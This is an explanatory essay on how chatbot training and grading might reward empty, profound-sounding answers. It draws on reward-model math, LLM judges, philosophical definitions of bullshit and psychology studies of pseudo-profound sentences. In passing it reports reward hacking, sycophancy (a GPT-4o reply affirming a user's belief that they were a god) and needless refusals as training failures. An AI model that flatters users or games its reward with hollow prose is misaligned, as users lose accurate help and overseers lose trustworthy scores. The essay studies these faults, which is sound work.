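# Detecting and Grading Empty but Profound-Sounding Language in AI Model Outputs

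## How are chatbots trained and graded, and why might empty answers score well?

Empty but profound-sounding language is text that seems insightful but makes only a trivial claim, or none, when put in plain words. Philosophers and psychologists study it and related kinds of language under the name "bullshit". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce it on any subject and in any quantity. Developers train these models partly on judgments, made by people or other programs, about which answers are good. Those judgments may favor answers that only sound insightful. If this happens often enough, training could make chatbots produce more empty language than they otherwise would.

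Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How can I sleep better?" It could answer, "Have your last coffee at least six hours before you go to bed." Or it could answer, "Sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence. Honour the rhythm that already lives within you, and rest will unfold."

The first answer gives the reader one thing to do, but its six-hour figure looks doubtful. *The Effect of Consuming Caffeine Before Late Afternoon/Evening Training or Competition*, a systematic review, cites controlled research in which caffeine taken six hours before bedtime shortened sleep by 41 minutes. In a randomised trial, *Dose and timing effects of caffeine on subsequent sleep*, participants who took 400 mg (roughly four cups of coffee) eight hours before bed lay awake in the night for an estimated 21 minutes longer than when they took it twelve hours before. A 100 mg dose had no significant effect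 at any of the times tested. Six hours is therefore probably too short a gap for a heavy coffee drinker and may be needlessly strict for someone who has one small cup. A reader with access to the research can find this flaw in the answer and correct it.

Nobody can test the second answer this way, because it is unclear what a trial would measure or what result would count against it. A reader may like the answer, and may even come away with a sensible thought about not worrying in bed, but the reader will have supplied that thought.

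### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, to produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer users. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows the difference with the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has also gone through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

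Two of those later stages matter here. In instruction fine-tuning, developers show the model many requests with good answers and adjust it, token by token, to make such answers more probable. In preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers of its own, and developers give it a signal about which whole answer is better. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard recipe in 2022.

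Developers use comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to the question about sleep, but most people can read two answers and pick one. Picking is also much easier than writing, so companies pay raters to do it in bulk. Some rating forms have five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly discard the steps and keep only the two texts, labeled "chosen" and "rejected".

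That label holds less information than it seems to. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong. The label also doesn't record why the rater chose that answer. One rater might pick an answer for its accuracy, another for its warmth, and a third because its writer seemed to have thought hard about life, but the label is the same in all three cases.

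Developers can ask for more than a preference. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), DeepMind researchers split every answer into a claim and a supporting quotation. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then said which answer they preferred. The line about the self and its silence would fit this format badly because no quotation could establish it. An ordinary preference comparison has no step that would reveal this.

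### The reward model

Preference training needs scores for far more answers than people could ever read, so developers train a second model to predict what the raters would choose. This is the reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number, r. To connect the numbers with the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

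P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. This means the reward model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% with no gap and about 95% with a gap of 3. During training, each pair of answers adds a loss of −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so adjusting the model to reduce the total loss raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

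The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. Therefore, no particular score means "worthless", and the formula has no separate penalty for saying nothing. An empty answer scores low only to the extent that answers like it lost their comparisons.

### Training against the score

With the reward model in place, the chatbot writes answers to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left to itself this process can end in nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, and maximise

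average reward − β × KL

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have drifted from the earlier model's, and β sets the price of drifting. (A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the chatbot on the pairs themselves and skips the separate reward model, but it rests on the same formula for preferences.)

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. If two answers were equally probable before training, the exact solution to the problem above makes the odds between them e^(gap/β). If raters pick the grander answer 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of 0.2. When β is 1, the trained chatbot also gives the grander answer 55% of the time. When β is 0.1, the odds become e^2, about 7.4 to 1, and the chatbot gives the grander answer 88% of the time. These figures are invented,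 and real training does not reach the exact solution.

This matters because developers want answers that serve users, but the score only predicts which answers paid raters would pick. The usual warning is the popular version of Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about economic statistics: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, the score and the real quality typically rise together for a while, and then the score keeps rising while the quality falls.

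Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes verbosity, sycophancy and fabricated reasoning among its forms in language models. Lambert lists common symptoms in early chat models, including stock phrases, needless refusals, and answers that repeat and hedge so much that they are uninformative.

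Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Lambert describes a case from April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o. A user wrote of feeling like both a god and a prophet, and the reply began "That's incredibly powerful" and went on to affirm the claim. Sycophancy and emptiness overlap in practice, but they are separate faults. A flattering answer can make a definite but false claim, such as that a user's flawed proof is correct, and a solemn paragraph about the nature of time can be empty without flattering anyone.

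Some training doesn't use a learned stand-in for human judgment. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer or run the code, and developers then reward the model for being right, so fine phrasing earns it nothing. Lambert describes rapid growth in this kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But no such check exists for advice, essays, interpretation or conversation about the meaning of life, where one would expect empty prose to turn up.

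### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or choose between two. A well-known early prompt, written for the chatbot test MT-Bench, tells the judge to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to be swayed by their length or order. The prompt does not explain how to distinguish depth from the appearance of depth.

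Developers use such judges for two purposes. One is evaluation: the judge compares the answers of two chatbots over many questions, and the developers report how often each one wins. The other is training. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model reads two answers together with a written principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better, and these choices take the place of human comparisons. A newer practice gives the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular request. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, describe it as a way of extending reinforcement learning to domains where nobody can verify the answer. A constitution in this sense applies to every request alike, whereas a rubric usually belongs to one request or one field. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write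 the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here each s is the judge's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. According to Shan and Shao, the advantage over an ordinary reward model is that people can read the criteria and see what earned the points.

How much a rubric helps against emptiness depends on its criteria. Suppose a rubric for the question about sleep gives 3 points for naming a specific action and 2 for a thoughtful tone. The coffee answer, which is rather curt, gets 3 and the answer about silence gets 2. Without the first criterion, the coffee answer gets 0 and the answer about silence still gets 2. Real rubrics mix both kinds of criteria. Lambert reprints one for a request about a museum exhibition of mysterious artefacts. It requires the answer to include exactly five distinct artefacts, which anyone can count, and to convey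 "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which tone alone might satisfy.

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and model judgments is that human preference data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model data have less noise but more bias. The bias is the greater worry here. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a judge that overrates solemn prose will do so repeatedly, and training can exploit that error. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) distinguishes how well a judge judges from how much it improves the systems it guides, and the two do not always go together. If developers train a chatbot on one judge's scores and then test it with another judge that has the same weakness, the test will record the resulting flaw as an improvement.

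### Why emptiness might escape the penalty

In *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. They note that a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by this definition, so they separately measure informativeness, meaning whether the answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. A grader that looks only for errors doesn't measure informativeness, so it can mark down the coffee answer for its claim about six hours but has no grounds to mark down the answer about the conversation between the self and its silence.

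In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest the same mechanism for vagueness, a related fault. Vague statements may be harder to falsify, and raters may therefore have penalised them less in the data used to train reward models. They compare an answer about exercise, visceral fat and diabetes risk with one saying that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". The second answer still makes a small claim, so applying this explanation to completely empty answers is an extrapolation.

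Empty answers could plausibly score well because they contain no errors to penalize, but this depends on the rater. Suppose a rater gives an answer credit u for useful content and s for how good it sounds, and subtracts d for each error noticed, with p the chance of noticing one. A specific answer with one mistake then scores u + s − pd on average, while an empty answer scores only its own s. If the rater never checks anything, p is zero and neither answer is penalized. Such a rater will favour the empty answer only if it sounds better, and may just as readily favour a confident invention that includes a precise number. A rater who does check is attending to content, and is likely to notice when there isn't any. Having no errors therefore helps an empty answer most when the rater catches mistakes but gives little credit for information.

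An empty answer could score well because it can't be proved wrong or because of how it sounds, and the evidence has to address both possibilities. It also has to show that raters or judges fail to mark emptiness down, that the reward model learns this from their choices, and that optimisation then acts on it strongly enough to change what the chatbot writes. If any of these steps fails, the hypothesis's conclusion doesn't follow. A chatbot's empty writing is not by itself evidence for the hypothesis, because it could come from the web text used to train every base model, which is full of horoscopes, mission statements and bad sermons.

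## What makes a text empty rather than vague, false or difficult?

To find out whether training makes chatbots write more emptily, researchers must first decide which answers count as empty. Philosophers and psychologists offer conflicting definitions. Some concern the speaker's attitude to the truth, while others concern only the words. The choice matters for grading chatbots because graders usually have only the words to judge.

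### Indifference to truth

The best-known definition comes from *On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988), a philosopher's essay about everyday talk, which finds the essence of bullshit in an "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to keep track of the truth because he wants to lead people away from it. Frankfurt's bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and hides that he isn't trying to describe the world, so what he says may be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing and still be at fault because of how it was made.

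Frankfurt's main example is an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out, told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He answered with disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt doubts that it happened quite this way and thinks the reaction absurdly intolerant, but he uses it to isolate the fault. Pascal had described her feeling very specifically without caring whether the description was accurate. She wasn't lying, since she did feel bad. Yet her sentence wasn't empty either, because anyone can understand it and it told Wittgenstein something true about her condition.

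Frankfurt comes close to describing emptiness when he discusses "hot air", talk that communicates no more than if the speaker had merely exhaled. He finds the comparison helpful, but he doesn't make lack of content part of his definition. Just before that passage, he rejects "nonsense" and "trivial" as marks of bull because bull can have meaning and importance.

### Unclarity that nobody can clear up

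The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was more bothered by academic prose. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, he points out that the Oxford English Dictionary has two entries for the noun "bullshit". The first, "nonsense, rubbish", describes a product. The second is "trivial or insincere talk or writing", where "insincere" refers to the speaker's state of mind. Cohen thinks Frankfurt analysed the insincere kind and took it for the only kind.

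Cohen is interested in what he calls unclarifiable unclarity. A text has this fault if it is obscure and nobody can clarify it, because readers would not recognise any apparent clarification as a version of the original. His example is a sentence by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar, who describes dialectic as a form of explanation adapted to "the determinant intervention of class struggle in the very fabric of history". Cohen says the sentence sounds pretty good if you read it quickly, and he recommends reading it slowly. He adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker.

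A statement can meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose a salesman tells customers that every car has had only one owner, without ever looking at the papers. That is bullshit by Frankfurt's definition, but the statement is clear, a customer can check it, and it may be true. Now suppose a student admires Balibar's sentence, believes it, and repeats it in a seminar. The student cares about the truth, so Frankfurt's definition doesn't apply, but if Cohen is right about the sentence, the student has still told the seminar nothing.

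Cohen prints a letter from the philosopher Michael Otsuka that explains how honest people come to write this way. Otsuka suggests that many academics, perhaps especially graduate students, are trying to be profound rather than obscure. Even they can see that their clear sentences aren't profound, but nobody can easily show this of their hopelessly unclear ones, so they can go on believing that those are. Trying to be profound therefore tends to make their writing obscure. Training that rewarded apparent depth could favor obscure sentences in a chatbot in the same way, whether or not the chatbot had any attitude to truth.

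Cohen concludes that critics should attack the product rather than the process, which they can't see. This is good advice for graders too. If a definition depends on the writer's state of mind, graders have to guess what that state was, and with a language model it isn't clear what they would be guessing about.

Psychologists are closer to Cohen than their language suggests. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) begin with Frankfurt in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, but they define their subject as seemingly impressive assertions that speakers present as true and meaningful and that are "actually vacuous". One of their examples is "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", a random collection of buzzwords in grammatical order. They contrast it with "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract", which they call mere nonsense. The grammatical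 order matters because it implies that someone put the words together to communicate something. Their definition therefore requires an impression of meaning, which excludes gibberish.

Random assembly is a good reason for these researchers to think their sentences are vacuous, but it isn't proof. Cohen allows that someone trying to produce bullshit may produce good sense by accident, and a program that shuffles buzzwords could also produce a sentence that makes sense.

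### Deepities

Some sentences sound deep even though anyone can explain what they mean. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls one sort "deepities". In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Stepping In Contemplative Bullshit* (2013), he defines a deepity as a proposition that seems important, true and profound because it is ambiguous. It has one reading that is true but trivial and another that is plainly false but would be earth-shaking if it were true. The listener combines the truth of the first reading with the importance of the second.

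Dennett's example is "Love is just a word." Philosophy Talk's *On Deepities and Bullshit* uses quotation marks to separate the readings. "Love" is a word, like "cheese", but love itself, which people feel for their children, is not. Quillette's *Deepities and the Politics of Pseudo-Profundity* (2018) applies the same analysis to the slogan "all politics is identity politics", which it finds true but irrelevant on one reading and relevant but false on the other.

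A chatbot might tell a tired user, "Sleeplessness is all in the mind." If this means that the brain controls sleep, it is true but unhelpful. If it means that people with insomnia are imagining it and could decide to stop, it would be very important if it were true, but it is false.

Cohen's definition doesn't cover deepities, because a reader can clarify a deepity in two ways, and each result is recognisably a version of what the speaker said. A fact-checker who picks the trivial reading may also accept the deepity. A definition of emptiness that covers only meaningless sentences would exclude deepities.

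### Can a language model be indifferent to truth?

In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They define soft bullshit as speech or text produced without concern for its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it has some, its design directs them at convincing text rather than accurate text. They are more tentative about hard bullshit, since that depends on whether a program can intend to pass itself off as a normal partner in conversation.

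They admit that a rock has no concern for truth either, and that nobody calls rocks bullshitters, but they answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like assertions. The blog post *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* rejects this approach as a category mistake. It argues that indifference is an attitude, so only something with beliefs and intentions can be indifferent, and a language model is no more indifferent to truth than a mathematical function is to its output. The post recommends asking instead whether a system has access to knowledge that people can verify, whether it can draw logical inferences, and whether anyone can audit how it produced its answer.

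Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, defend the opposite view and treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They replace intention with effective intent, the outcome a model prioritises, such as a satisfied customer, and belief with effective belief, the way the model internally represents reality. They estimate effective belief by presenting a statement as a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability the model gives to "true", which they can then compare with the model's claims to users. If the claims follow the model's effective beliefs and those beliefs are wrong, they treat the error as an honest mistake. If the claims bear no relation to those beliefs, they count the model as indifferent.

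This doesn't refute the category objection, because a critic can reply that a probability is not a belief. But the measurement is useful even if that question remains open, because it tests whether a model's claims depend on its own estimate of what is true.

The measurement doesn't help much with emptiness, though. It requires a statement that the model can mark as true or false, and "Sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence" isn't one. A model could also pass the test by matching every factual claim to its effective beliefs, and still put solemn padding between those claims.

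*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) argues that, in higher education, the rhetoric of the Frankfurtian critique undermines emerging strategies for reducing harm, but it leaves room for better-targeted critical concepts. Emptiness may be one of them, because a critic can identify it in a text without a theory of machine minds.

### The "Machine Bullshit" taxonomy

Liang and colleagues also sort the text itself into four classes, adapting Bergstrom and West's classification of human bullshit. They take their examples from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

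- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent and superficially persuasive but lacks substance. In the example, a red car "combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone".
- **Paltering** uses literal truths to mislead. An assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks.
- **Weasel words** avoid a firm statement through vague qualifiers, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases."
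- **Unverified claims** assert something without evidence, such as that a drone system significantly reduces delivery time.

Only empty rhetoric directly concerns emptiness. Paltering works because the reader takes away a definite message, in this case that the fund is a good investment. An unverified claim is also definite, and may turn out to be correct. Weasel words are a borderline case because enough qualifiers can reduce a claim to almost nothing. The example sentence would be true if the product had helped one customer once. Most vague sentences still have some content, though.

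Results about empty rhetoric need careful interpretation because the class is broader than pseudo-profound language and has a different aim. The sentence about the car is meant to sound attractive, and few readers would call it deep. Liang and colleagues' full definition also covers text that offers "no actionable or factual insight", which would include a good message of condolence.

People also found these labels hard to apply. In two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, raters' agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of the task. Their AI judge matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but there can be a majority even when individual raters hardly agree. Breaking the judgment into smaller questions might improve agreement,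 and would at least show where two raters disagree.

### Telling emptiness from its neighbours

The table gives invented answers to the previous section's question, "How can I sleep better?" Each answer shows one fault, except the last, which shows a virtue that people can mistake for a fault.

| Kind of text | Invented answer | In plain words | Is it empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptiness | "Sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence." | No restatement that readers would recognise | Yes |
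| Vagueness | "Changing some of your evening habits may help." | Something you do in the evening may be keeping you awake. | No, but it claims little |
| Jargon | "Minimise adenosine antagonism before sleep onset." | Avoid caffeine before bed. | No |
| Platitude | "Everybody needs a good night's sleep." | The same | Only if the answer presents it as an insight |
| Hallucination | "A Norwegian trial found that eating a pear at noon doubles deep sleep." | The same | No: it is definite and made up |
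| Flattery | "You ask this with rare self-awareness." | You are an impressive person. | Not as praise, but it can't replace an answer |
| Honest difficulty | "An early night can fail because sleep depends on both time awake and circadian phase." | You may lie awake because you haven't been up long enough, or because your body clock isn't ready. | No |

Jargon and difficulty are the easiest to confuse with emptiness, because a reader may understand nothing in any of the three cases. Jargon can be replaced with ordinary words, usually fewer of them. A difficult idea stays difficult in ordinary words, because the reader still has to understand, for example, how two causes work together. Anyone rewording an empty sentence has to decide what it should have meant.

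One answer can have several of these faults. A chatbot might invent a study, describe it in jargon and finish by praising the user's inner wisdom. The faults still need separate labels, because fact-checking would remove the invented study and leave the rest.

### What about charitable readers?

A determined reader can find meaning in almost anything. Pennycook and colleagues also used the random sentence "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which someone could interpret as saying that people worry less about details when they see the whole picture. That is a sensible thought, so perhaps the sentence wasn't empty.

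Cohen requires a clarification to be recognisable as a version of the original, which answers part of this objection. Another reader could take the same sentence to mean that meditation reduces distraction, and a third that the universe is fundamentally at peace. Nothing in the wording makes one of these readings more likely than the others. If several people restate a passage separately and their versions have little in common, they have probably supplied the meaning themselves.

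Readers may agree on what an answer means without having learned it from the answer. Ten readers of the line about silence might all write "relax before bed" because anyone would guess that from the question. A grader could check by asking other people to guess the advice from the question alone. If their guesses match what the readers wrote, there is no reason to credit the answer with that advice.

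Difficult texts must be read charitably. Cohen says that defending Hegel or Heidegger against the charge of bullshit means showing that what they said, "resourcefully construed, makes sense". He declines to define "clear" and accepts that people with different background beliefs will apply different standards, but says some of them may be wrong. A layperson may fail to restate a paragraph of algebraic topology that a mathematician would find routine. Graders who don't know the subject should therefore be able to answer "can't tell", and a failed restatement should count against a text only when the person attempting it knew enough to succeed.

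### Poetry, comfort and ritual

Good poetry can be hard to clarify, and Cohen sees that his definition could wrongly include it. He considers exempting poems because their authors present them as poems, but this would make the definition depend on the author's intentions, which he wants to avoid. He instead exempts texts that are valuably suggestive, meaning that they stimulate thought and can be fruitfully interpreted in more than one way.

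That exemption is too generous for grading chatbots, because the line about silence is suggestive too. Cohen himself suspects that many academics get away with a lot of bullshit because some of their unclarifiable sentences are suggestive, which leads readers to expect the same of the rest.

A grader can look at the request instead. If the user asked how to sleep better, the line about silence doesn't tell them anything they wanted to know. The same line may be weak in a poem about lying awake, but it doesn't fail in that way if a poem is what the user asked for. The same words can therefore be empty in one conversation and acceptable in another. Cohen might object to this, but the difference comes from the request, which the grader can read, and not from anything hidden in the writer's mind.

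Comfort and ritual should be treated similarly. A parent writes that a sick child has kept the whole house awake for three nights, and the chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry. That sounds exhausting." The reply contains almost no information, and the parent may want none. Greetings, thanks, blessings and wedding vows also have purposes besides informing people. Frankfurt makes a comparable exception for the bull session, a conversation in which friends try out opinions that they may not hold. It differs from bullshit because the friends don't pretend to believe everything they say.

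The exception does not cover text that pretends to offer an insight. If the parent asks how to get through a fourth night and the chatbot answers, "Exhaustion is the soul discovering its own depth," it has given a supposed insight instead of advice.

### A definition that a grader can apply

These distinctions lead to a working definition. A passage is empty if it gives the impression of insight, the user wanted insight or information, and an informed reader who tries to put the passage in plain words finds one of the following:

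1. **No claim.** The reader can't produce a restatement that others would recognise as a version of the passage. ("Sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence.")
2. **A trivial claim.** Almost anyone who could ask the question would already know the answer. ("The night you have shapes the day you get", which means that bad sleep makes you tired.)
3. **A slide between two readings.** One reading is true but trivial, the other is striking but false, and the passage seems deep only while the reader keeps them together. ("Sleeplessness is all in the mind.")
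4. **A claim unconnected to the question.** The restatement is definite and may be true, but it makes no difference to what the user asked. ("Remember that even the dolphin rests only half its brain at a time.")

The fourth condition comes from Cohen's observation that a clear sentence can still be obscure in context if nobody can see why the speaker said it. This condition needs a limit, because Frankfurt warns that "not to the purpose" also describes innocent digressions. A remark about dolphins counts as empty when it replaces good advice, but is only a digression when it comes after the advice.

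A grader should write down the restatement before choosing a label. Another grader can then dispute the restatement, which is easier than arguing over whether an answer feels hollow. Graders should judge truth separately from emptiness. The coffee answer's six-hour figure is doubtful, but the answer meets none of the four conditions. Graders should also judge each passage separately, since an answer may give five useful pieces of advice and then end with an empty line about the wisdom of the night.

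## Why do people find empty sentences profound?

A grader who follows that definition has to restate a passage in plain words before judging it. Most readers don't do this, and raters who compare hundreds of chatbot answers may not either. Pennycook and colleagues gave people random sentences like the ones in the previous section and asked how profound each one was, without asking them to restate it.

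### Rating random sentences

The sentences came from two websites that randomly combine buzzwords into grammatical sentences. One takes its words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a bestselling author on alternative medicine, and the other uses a list of profound-sounding words compiled by its creator. A typical result is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events."

The researchers told participants only that the statements came from "relevant websites". They asked them to think for a moment about what each statement might mean and then rate it as 1 ("not at all profound"), 2 ("somewhat profound"), 3 ("fairly profound"), 4 ("definitely profound") or 5 ("very profound"). In the first study, 279 Canadian students gave ten random sentences an average rating of 2.6. About 82% of the students averaged 2 or higher, and 27% averaged above 3.

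The procedure probably raised these ratings somewhat. Four of the five options mean that a sentence has some depth, so someone who clicked at random would average 3. More than a third of the students failed a check on whether they had read the instructions, although excluding those students made little difference. The instructions also imply that there is a meaning to find. Pennycook and colleagues accept that people may assume anyone who writes a statement for a psychology study means something by it. But people usually assume the same of a chatbot's answer, so this part of the procedure is fairly realistic.

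In three later studies, the researchers recruited American adults online, and in two of these they added other kinds of sentences for comparison. Motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", use plain language, and people conventionally regard them as profound. Mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", have an obvious meaning and aren't meant to sound profound.

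| Study | People analysed | Random sentences | Motivational quotations | Mundane statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | – | – |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 | – | – |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72 (includes real tweets by Chopra) | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | 3.13 | – |

Study 2 also included ten of Chopra's real tweets, which the researchers picked for their vagueness. Participants rated these slightly higher than the random sentences, at 2.77, and people who rated one set highly tended strongly to rate the other highly too (r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The random sentences are therefore a reasonable stand-in for at least some of what people write.

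Participants rated the plain motivational lines as more profound than the buzzwords in both studies that compared the two. They rated the buzzwords well above the mundane statements, which are true and which anyone can understand, and 80% of the ratings for mundane statements were 1. That isn't foolish, because participants were asked how profound the sentences were, not how useful. A new parent who had asked for advice might well prefer the line about babies to the one about exponential space time events, so these ratings can't show which answer a rater would choose in preference training.

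### Generous raters and poor detectors

To see who gives random sentences high ratings, the researchers used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who did better on this test gave the random sentences lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33), as did students with better vocabularies (−0.37). A second set of reasoning problems, used in all four studies, gave correlations between −0.21 and −0.34. The website Clearer Thinking reports a negative relationship between ratings and IQ in its own data.

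These correlations are consistent but modest. A correlation of −0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in ratings, so many careful thinkers must have rated the sentences as at least somewhat profound.

The correlations are also hard to interpret, because a high rating for a random sentence can come from a general habit of rating things highly or from a failure to notice that the sentence is empty. Suppose Ana gives both the motivational quotations and the random sentences an average rating of 4, Ben gives both an average of 2, and Chloe gives the quotations 4 and the random sentences 2. Ben and Chloe seem equally hard to fool if we look only at the random sentences, but Ben gives low ratings to both sets, and only Chloe has told them apart.

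Pennycook and colleagues therefore subtract each person's average for the random sentences from that person's average for the quotations. They call the difference "bullshit sensitivity". It is 0 for Ana and for Ben, and 2 for Chloe. (Signal detection theory offers a more rigorous way to make the same separation.)

Some participants were clearly like Ana. People who rated the random sentences highly tended to rate the quotations highly too, with correlations of 0.38 in Study 3 and 0.43 in Study 4. In Study 3, 22 of the 114 participants even found unusual depth in mundane statements such as "Most people enjoy some sort of music", and they also rated the random sentences higher than everyone else did.

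The evidence that reflective people are better at telling the sets apart is weaker. In Study 3, participants' scores on the reasoning problems correlated with sensitivity at 0.23. In Study 4 the correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant, though it was 0.19 and significant among people who did not report knowing who Chopra was. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists a 2019 replication of Pennycook and colleagues by Bainbridge and colleagues, with a mixed outcome. In the first of its two studies, people who tend to see patterns where none exist were worse at telling profound statements from pseudo-profound ones, but the second study was less conclusive.

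Another weakness of the sensitivity score is that the two sets of sentences differ in style as well as content. Anyone who dislikes New Age vocabulary will get a high score without looking for meaning in either set. Pennycook and colleagues say that a better test would match the sets more closely, and that knowing Chopra's style may have helped some people spot the random sentences.

The quotations are also a doubtful standard of depth. "A river cuts through a rock, not because of its power but its persistence" means roughly that you should keep trying. If a chatbot said this to someone who had already been trying for years, the claim would be trivial under the working definition. A person or program could therefore score well on sensitivity and still fail to detect platitudes.

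An older experiment, which Pennycook and colleagues describe, shows how readily people can accept statements that seem to be about them. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave students a personality test and, a week later, gave each of them what looked like a personal profile. The profiles were identical, and Forer had copied their 13 statements from an astrology book. One was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Every student accepted at least 8 of the 13. These statements are vague rather than empty, since they do claim something, but the claim fits almost anyone. Users could accept a chatbot's comments on their character just as readily.

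### Can readers find real meaning in random sentences?

Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objects that the researchers decided beforehand that the sentences were bullshit because a computer had generated them. He thinks they should have looked at what the sentences did for readers. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. She found it interesting and kept thinking about it after he told her where it came from.

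Dalton then explains what it could mean. In Buddhism, he writes, "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that the mind attaches itself to, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He also points to Zen koans, such as the question about the sound of one hand clapping, which he thinks have inspired insight without making ordinary sense.

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016), in *It's still bullshit*, give two answers to the objection that readers may find real meaning in such sentences. The first is that bullshit depends on how someone produced it, so a sentence can still be bullshit when a reader finds it profound. The second is that if high ratings came from real meanings that thoughtful readers had worked out, more reflective people should give higher ratings. At the least, the usual negative correlation between reflectiveness and ratings should weaken for the sentences in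 which readers most easily find meaning. To test this, the researchers compared the five highest-rated random sentences from Study 2 with the five lowest-rated. The top five included "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth" (2.87), and the bottom five included "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity" (2.16). Scores on the reasoning problems had a correlation of −0.36 with ratings of the top five and −0.23 with ratings of the bottom five, so the negative correlation was, if anything, stronger for the sentences that people rated most profound.

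The answer about production makes any random sentence bullshit by definition, but it doesn't support the 2015 paper's further claim that such sentences are vacuous. The re-analysis is better evidence, though it can't show that reflective readers found no meaning. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that these readers may find a meaning and then realise that they constructed it themselves.

Dalton's reading of the sentence about wholeness deserves to be taken seriously because it relies on a vocabulary that many people share. If several Buddhists independently produced the same reading, the sentence would pass the previous section's test for having a claim. His other main example would probably fail the test. He says he can't propose a literal interpretation of "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", but that the words have a transformative effect on him. That may well be true,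 and a high profundity rating would be an honest report of that effect on him, but another reader could not learn from it what the sentence claims.

### Does a famous name add depth?

Readers usually know who wrote an obscure sentence, and the author's name can change how they interpret it. Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, argues that readers of intellectual gurus too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". An admirer who can't follow a sentence finds it easier to conclude that the thought was too deep for plain words than that the author wrote badly. Sperber argues that this may lead to runaway overappreciation across a population of admirers.

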